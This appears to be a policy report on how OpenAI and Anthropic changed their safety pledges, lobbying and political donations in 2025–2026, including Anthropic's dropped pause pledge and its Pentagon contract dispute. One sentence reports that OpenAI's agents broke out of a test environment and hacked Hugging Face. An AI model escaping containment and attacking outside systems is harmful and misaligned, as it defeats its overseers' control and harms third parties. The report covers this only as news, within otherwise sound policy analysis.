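| June 2026 | Public policy agenda | Compulsory federal testing, and support for three state safety laws | No change of government |
| September 2026 | Briefing for reporters | Support for two federal bills requiring independent audits | No change of government |

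Altman made three proposals to the Senate in 2023: an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety standards with tests for abilities such as self-copying, and audits by independent experts.

OpenAI was less supportive of specific bills, even under Biden. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over serious harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Trump's victory therefore cannot explain the company's dislike of state AI laws.

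After the election, OpenAI wanted federal rules to be less binding. Its March 2025 submission proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, and Altman rejected the idea in favor of a single light-touch framework. The licence he proposed in 2023 would have applied to developers rather than to each release, but either requirement would have let the government keep a powerful model off the market. OpenAI also supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The House passed the moratorium as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it.

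OpenAI's change of position on regulation is the best evidence in its record that elections influence its policy positions. Altman asked for licensing when the White House was considering binding rules, and opposed pre-release approval when the White House also opposed it. But DeepSeek had released R1 on inauguration day, and OpenAI's submission discussed competition with China at length. A company worried about Chinese rivals might have made the same arguments to a Democratic president.

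### Support for binding rules in 2026

OpenAI again supported binding rules by mid-2026. In its 3 June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasize public reporting, whistleblower protection and enforceable penalties. It also wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and set up a system of independent assessors. Those requests revive much of what Altman proposed in 2023, but not the licence.

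The company still wanted federal law to override state law, but only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". In 2025 it had asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, now hoped that large states would "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". The Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence on government, quotes him in *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026) and sees this as an attempt to co-opt state policy.

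OpenAI changed its position fastest in Illinois. It had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees told the company they were disappointed. Within weeks it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In September, Lehane said the company was backing two bipartisan federal bills that would require independent audits of AI laboratories, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. OpenAI signed Trump's voluntary accord the same month.

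Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout, so a change of government does not explain OpenAI's shift. OpenAI may have accepted regulation early because it expected Democrats to do well in November. That might explain the federal proposals, but it does not explain well why OpenAI suddenly changed its position on a state bill in Illinois just after staff objected.

New evidence about the technology is a more plausible explanation for the September announcement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yildirim also notes that the public had turned sharply against AI and data centers, which gave politicians in both parties a reason to demand rules.

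A company gives up little by endorsing a law that has already been enacted. California and New York had both enacted theirs in 2025, so OpenAI would have to comply whatever it thought of them. Its endorsements of SB 315 and the two federal bills are more informative because none of the three was law yet when the company backed them.

OpenAI's records show that it is spending more on lobbying. The Revolving Door Project counts $5.01 million from 2023 to 2025, or about $420,000 a quarter, and $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026. The records do not show whether OpenAI argued for the same things in private as in public.

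### A safety framework that allows for rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. The company revised it on 15 April 2025, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework requires strong safeguards before release. A rival then releases a similar model with weak ones. Before relaxing its own safeguards, OpenAI would have to:

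- confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risks;
- announce publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The announcement would at least give outsiders a chance to object. The test of overall risk is much weaker, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second adds little risk. If every company applied the same reasoning, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

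OpenAI added the clause 12 weeks after both Trump's inauguration and the release of R1. The wording suggests that competition was the reason, as does Anthropic's addition of a similar exception to its own framework in October 2024, before the election. Politics may still have mattered indirectly. If the government had punished unsafe releases, a rival would have been less likely to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and OpenAI would have had less need for an exception.

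The April 2025 version also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI is among the companies that have loosened their commitments to pause.

### The Brockmans' $50 million

Greg Brockman had given very little to federal politics before 2025. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* puts his largest earlier gift at $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. WIRED's figure is $5,400, which may combine two gifts, since the legal limit was then $2,700 per election. The Revolving Door Project reports that he gave $2,700 to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman, in 2018.

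In September 2025 the couple gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, and $25 million to Leading the Future, a new super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) dates its gift to 12 September, and Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift* gives the same date for the gift to MAGA Inc.

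Greg Brockman and his spouse gave MAGA Inc. a total of $25 million, though some reports give higher totals. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million*, wrote that each spouse gave $25 million and attributed this to the Brennan Center. But the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) says that they gave that sum "together". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* and an NBC News analysis carried by The Independent, both based on FEC records, report $12.5 million each.

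Lake and the Revolving Door Project also say that the couple gave Leading the Future $50 million, the amount the super PAC said they would give. Its filing for 2025 records $25 million from them, $12.5 million each, which was just under half of the $50.1 million it raised in donations that year. Nearly all the rest came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows the Brockmans' gifts unchanged at the end of March 2026.

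In a post on New Year's Eve, Brockman wrote that the country "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. The month he made the gifts, he had publicly thanked Trump at a White House event, saying that "this administration has really embraced AI". Brockman could have meant the MAGA Inc. gift to win access, to reward a policy he liked or to help Republicans in the midterms. It cannot have been a hedge on a presidential race, because it came ten months after Trump had won his last permitted term.

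No other OpenAI executive gave on this scale in 2025. Gizmodo found that Altman's largest gifts were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman.

### The second $25 million

Leading the Future told The New York Times in February 2026 that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it still had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned why on 30 September, when the Times reported a message Brockman had sent to OpenAI's staff in June. He wrote that they had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company".

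The decision was thus at least three months old when the press announced it, and the words "at this time" left him free to donate later. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, so staff complaints may not have been his only reason. But the message mentions the distraction for people at OpenAI, which makes their complaints the best-supported explanation. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to oppose Leading the Future, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

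### How separate the company was

OpenAI has consistently said the money was personal. On 1 June 2026, the company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It added that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations", and that employees who donate speak for themselves.

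The super PAC's 2025 filing shows no contribution from OpenAI, which supports the claim about money. But this may not have been entirely by choice, because OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and federal law bars contractors from giving to super PACs.

The claim of separation is weaker. Lehane and others advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. Lehane says he was consulted at the start and is no longer involved. He told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

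Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that none of its organizations had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president. Outsiders cannot check who funded the group, because 501(c)(4) groups do not have to publish their donors.

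Leading the Future's positions also changed along with OpenAI's for a time. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, and the super PAC supported New York's safety law after spending millions against the legislator who sponsored it. OpenAI could still have had influence, but it is equally possible that both were adjusting to laws they could no longer stop.

### Employees on the other side

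The objections inside OpenAI peaked at a tense meeting with Lehane in May 2026, when employees pressed the company to explain its relationship with Leading the Future. Kwon previewed the resulting statement for staff on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

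Several employees went further and funded the other side. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven employees had given the Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 by mid-July. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it, and Wolfe, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable.

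He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's safety law, who was running for Congress. People who named OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. All three are Democrats, and Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024.

The employees' $215,000, the $200,000 for Bores's super PAC and the direct gifts add up to about $635,000, or roughly one dollar for every 39 that the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. The money still mattered to recipients such as the Guardrails Alliance, which had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June, more than a quarter of it from Cerón Uribe and Wu.

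The donors are also a small and unusual group. Transformer's June list of gifts by OpenAI employees has fewer than 20 names apart from Brockman, many of them researchers. Mission Local found that no other employee had given anywhere near as much as Brockman. Most employees do not appear in these records, and their absence could mean agreement, indifference or reluctance to oppose an executive in public.

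### A hedge or a disagreement

OpenAI's president funded Trump's super PAC, its chief executive gave to Democrats and to Trump's inauguration, and its researchers supported Democratic candidates. From the list of recipients alone, this might look like hedging by OpenAI.

The amounts don't support that reading. The hedging formula from the research on PACs, applied to dollars, gives a score of about 0.03, where 1 is an even split between the parties. This counts the $25 million for MAGA Inc. and Lightcap's $3,500 as Republican, and the $220,000 in direct gifts from employees, the $200,000 for Bores's super PAC and Altman's two gifts as Democratic. It leaves out Leading the Future, which supports candidates from both parties, and the inaugural gift, which would lower the score a little further.

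There is also little sign that anybody planned the combination. A company that wanted a hedge would be unlikely to have its researchers campaign against its president, or to publish a statement distancing itself from his chosen super PAC. The gifts to Leading the Future and the Guardrails Alliance are single-issue spending by people who disagree about AI regulation. Lehane's early advice gave the company some involvement in Leading the Future, but that is evidence that OpenAI's leadership wanted friendlier legislators, who would make hedging less necessary.

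The disagreement may still give the company some of the protection of a hedge, because OpenAI's employees have relationships with Democrats who want regulation and its president has one with Trump. But the same donations could anger both sides. In September 2026 about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse money from Leading the Future. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability told Inc. that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company".

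### What staff pressure achieved

Within about six weeks, employees appear to have changed OpenAI's position in Illinois, its public account of Leading the Future and Brockman's plans for the second $25 million. That is a better record than Google's staff had with the weapons promise in 2025, and it somewhat supports the hypothesis that staff can help hold a company to its pledges.

The pressure had limited effect. MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future kept the $50 million they had already received. Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June without the second gift, and it helped defeat Bores. None of the three changes required OpenAI to delay a product or give up revenue.

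Staff can also challenge political donations more easily than safety decisions. Employees could see from public filings what Brockman had given and object before he gave more. They often learn of a weakened safeguard or a rushed test through confidential work, and telling outsiders puts their jobs at some risk. Staff also don't always press for caution. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

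In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argued that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is "an essential safety mechanism", and that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

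The three have an obvious interest in how outsiders see their dismissal, and their letter concerns safety work, not donations. But they had been close enough to a serious incident to know how the company handled it. If their colleagues did become more cautious, OpenAI lost some of the internal pressure that had worked in June. That pressure would be harder to replace than a promise in a policy document, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed that summer's open letter on pacing AI development. Although a company cannot easily dismiss that many people at once, it can make each of them less willing to speak.

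## Anthropic: donations, a dropped pause pledge and a dispute with the Pentagon

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of its main safety pledges and refused to give up another. A new version of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February, omitted its promise to pause AI development when safeguards fell short. Two days later, the company rejected a Defense Department demand to lift its limits on military uses of its Claude models. Earlier that month, it had given $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The same president and Congress were in office throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the difference in how the company treated the two pledges.

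### The pause pledge of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It dealt with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous biological materials, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

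Each level came with its own safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with them. It would test a model every three months and each time its effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger early, about sixfold short of the real danger level, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would face the next before it became dangerous. If a test did trigger, the company would:

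- continue training if the next level's safeguards against theft were ready;
- otherwise stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious;
- write new tests and continue if it had been;
- keep training stopped until the safeguards were ready if the danger was real;
- lock down the model, and consider deleting it, if it had already passed the danger level.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

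The pledge had two weak points from the start. Anthropic judged its own test results, and its board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. The 2023 text also allowed looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building dangerous AI. In October 2024, before the presidential election, Anthropic widened that exception. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the company could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They call this an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote. Few people seem to have noticed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

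The policy did constrain the company for a time. In May 2025, four months after Trump took office, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, although it was not certain that its models had reached the threshold. That same month, it loosened the standard slightly by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

### What the February 2026 version changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is a complete rewrite. The main differences from the original are these:

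| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to commit to pausing alone |
| Safeguards for future models | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, and so on | Recommendations for the whole industry |
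| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
| Changes to the policy | Board, after consulting the trust | Board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the staff member responsible for the policy and a channel for employees to report violations anonymously. It mainly gave up promises about the future. For example, it turned its commitment to stronger security against theft by foreign states into a recommendation to the industry.

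The Risk Reports are the most useful addition. Each must assess the overall danger from the company's released models and some it uses only internally, and explain why the company went ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make much of the risk unavoidable, its board and the trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers have to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company publishes its safety goals but says they are not "hard commitments".

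The two remaining promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic would delay if it had such a model and clear evidence that no rival would have one soon. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model had better safeguards than its own and that those safeguards were good. If Anthropic had a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards and one careless rival were a month behind, neither promise would apply and the company could go ahead. The 2023 pledge would have required a pause, which would have been very costly, unless the situation counted as an emergency.

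The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026.

### The company's reasons

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blamed its dropping of the pause pledge on a combination of ambiguous test results, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. These reasons are close to the three general explanations for a dropped pledge: new evidence, politics and competition.

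The evidence mainly concerned biological weapons. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty is a good reason to replace the tests but a weaker one to drop the pause pledge, since not knowing whether a model is dangerous could also justify more caution.

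The argument about competition is more persuasive. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. But Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected the pledge to become harder to keep.

Companies rarely cite politics as a reason for weakening a safety pledge. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to require similar safeguards from everyone, but found that the federal government was prioritising competitiveness and growth instead. In the earlier example of a testing pledge, a rule requiring every company to test would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests, so the cost of testing would stay at 10 instead of rising to 16. A change of government that makes such a rule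 less likely therefore raises the expected cost of keeping the pledge, even if the penalty for breaking it stays the same.

Competition still looks like the main reason Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. The company added its exception for reckless rivals before Trump's election. After his inauguration, it activated expensive safeguards and kept the pledge for another 13 months. A different president might not have helped much either, because Congress passed no comprehensive AI law under Biden. Competitive pressure predated the election, which probably made Anthropic less hopeful that a law would solve the problem.

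### The critics' case

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting high risk will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. But they had never thought a pause was likely. They also accept Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. On balance, they prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

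That defense does little to protect the company's reputation for keeping promises. Anthropic itself said in 2023 that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund observe that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also list some fairly easy promises the company could have made instead, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for laws to slow AI development.

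Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, rejects the policy more completely. She argues that since the policy's first version Anthropic has focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products, and that it has now dropped a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the public lost little when Anthropic removed the pledge.

The largest public protest came nine months after the revision. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's supporting charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped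 its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is only partly fair. The company published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. However, that explanation does not contain the word "pause", so a reader who did not compare the two policies could easily have missed the most important change. On lobbying, 404 Media reports that Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols. This counts against a general charge that Anthropic opposes safety laws, though a company can support one bill and try to weaken another.

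*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. This doesn't mean that 1,000 people wanted the pause back, because the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and founders of other AI companies, as well as safety researchers. Tyler Johnston's signature is more telling because he founded the Midas Project, which had given Anthropic its best grade on the Seoul commitments in 2025.

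Anthropic's February argument about competition addresses the charge about the pause, but not the charge that the company is helping to create the race it warns about. Months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had described this problem in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

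Investors do not seem to have punished the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that its share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering ever. Buyers had only a day to consider the statement, but they had known about the dropped pledge for nine months. Anthropic had also warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

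### Gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026. The group supports public reporting by AI companies, export controls on AI chips and rules for the highest risks. It opposes preempting state AI laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It is tied to two super PACs, one for each party.

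On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million. It said both gifts were solely for education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The restriction was easy to miss because in February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had described the first gift as money to back candidates.

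The restriction matters less than it sounds, because money for one purpose can free up money for another. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on campaigns. If Anthropic's gift pays for the education, the group can spend the whole $20 million on campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, before the second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so at least three-quarters of that money came from other donors. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for the restriction, since it had contracts with the Defense Department and the law bars federal contractors from funding super PACs.

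Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also made personal donations, but Amodei and Anthropic gave to the same cause, so there is less reason to separate his political aims from the company's. A company PAC could add little to these sums under the legal limits.

The group that Anthropic funded has backed politicians in both parties. Reuters reports that it backed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee who had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. A week after Anthropic's first gift, the group's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores in New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

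This is single-issue spending rather than hedging, even though the recipients come from both parties. Blackburn and Bores have little in common apart from their support for AI regulation, and the group helped Bores against a rival super PAC's attacks. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the policies it supports, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and disclosure rules require little more of it when it already publishes most of the information.

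Anthropic had also angered the Trump administration. After the company opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused it of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. Amodei responded with a conciliatory statement, which 404 Media thought was meant to calm investors, but Anthropic went on to fund a group that opposed the administration's position on state laws.

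By October 2026, Anthropic was warning investors in its filing for the share offering that its positions on AI could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas among the possibilities. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the passage does not show how likely any of this is. Anthropic also told investors that it still expected to support political groups and speak out on AI policy.

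### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had been selling Claude to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The best record of how the dispute began is an appeals court opinion, which the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The dispute then moved quickly:

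- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".
- 4 March: Anthropic received notice of the decision by email.
- 6 March: the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September.

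Hegseth could object to Anthropic's terms without accusing the company of planning anything illegal, because a government may reasonably want to decide for itself how to use the tools it buys, within the law. But existing law may permit uses that a supplier considers dangerous, and AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers may not have foreseen. Agreeing to "any lawful use" would have left Anthropic with no contractual protection against uses the law did not address.

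### Court rulings and cost

On 25 September 2026 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation.

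If a supplier can be a security risk without wanting to harm the government, other contractors may risk exclusion simply by insisting on terms that the department dislikes. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the decision "troubling" and warning of more uncertainty for contractors. This criticism serves its members' interest in predictable contracts, but it also shows how the case could discourage other companies from setting limits.

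The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

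The financial cost is uncertain. The order affects the department and contractors that use Claude in the department's systems. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But its $1.5 trillion valuation two months after the court defeat suggests that investors thought it could bear the loss.

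### Why Anthropic kept one pledge and dropped the other

Fear of the government explains very little of Anthropic's conduct. Nobody in Washington had ordered it to drop the pause pledge, and it refused when Defense Secretary Hegseth personally demanded that it give up its limits on military use. A company that mainly wanted to please the administration would have accepted his terms.

The new framework took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei, probably by coincidence rather than as a concession to the Pentagon. The framework did not set the terms of military contracts, and Anthropic could hardly have rewritten the whole policy in a day. Anthropic had been under some pressure since Hegseth's January directive, but weakening the pause pledge did not give him what he had asked for.

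Competition also does not fully explain why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge but refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if careless rivals continued. The same reasoning could have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms, because Anthropic's refusal does not prevent surveillance if another company is willing to supply the AI for it.

One reason Anthropic treated the pledges differently may be that they had different purposes. The pause was meant to lower the risk of a catastrophe, which depends on what every developer does. The military limits kept Anthropic from taking part in particular uses of its own product, which it could achieve alone. This would be a principled reason, though companies can find one for almost any decision that suits them.

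It is easier to establish that Anthropic had more to lose from a long pause than from refusing the Pentagon. A long pause could have left it behind in the technology on which all its revenue depends. Refusing the Pentagon put at risk one large customer, some contractors and the company's relations with the government. In terms of the testing-pledge example, the government made keeping the military limits more damaging to Anthropic, but probably not more damaging than giving way.

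Giving way would also have been a public reversal within days, because Hegseth had set a deadline and named the term he wanted. The pause pledge depended on thresholds that Anthropic itself found ambiguous and covered a situation that had not arisen. The company could remove it before anyone could point to a model that should have triggered it. This difference fits the hypothesis from the donation and banking pledges that promises last longer when a breach is easy to recognize. Under the same hypothesis, even those promises should weaken once officials punish companies for keeping them, but Anthropic's military limits have so far survived that punishment.

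Google dropped its weapons promise under the same president without facing a comparable threat. Anthropic's leaders may care more about their limits. The limits were also narrower than Google's promise, since they allowed much military work and were what remained after one round of loosening. Anthropic's refusal is only nine months old, whereas Google kept its promise for more than six years. If the full court rules against Anthropic, keeping the limits will mean giving up the department's business for as long as Hegseth's policy lasts.

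## The two AI super PAC networks in the 2026 midterms

The two leading AI super PAC networks in the 2026 congressional elections were Leading the Future, which the Brockmans helped fund, and Public First, which includes a group that Anthropic funded. They disagree about AI regulation, and in one New York primary they spent more than $20 million for and against the same candidate.

### How the networks are built

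Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a Democratic leader, Josh Vlasto, and a Republican one, Zac Moffatt. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Vlasto had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Moffatt for Mitt Romney's campaign. The group mostly gives its money to other super PACs, which buy the ads. Public First launched some months later to counter it, with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, among its founders.

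*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, is the source for the transfers described below. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) is the source for the largest gifts to Leading the Future.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Parent group | A super PAC, which must name its donors | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, which need not |
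| Democratic arm | Think Big, with $20 million from the parent | Jobs and Democracy, with $19.4 million from within the network |
| Republican arm | American Mission, with $20 million from the parent | Defending Our Values, with $8.2 million from within the network |
| Also in the network | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group | Public First PAC, which works with both parties |
| Largest known funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, which it barred from use in elections |
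| Main aim | One national AI standard with light regulation | Stronger AI safeguards |

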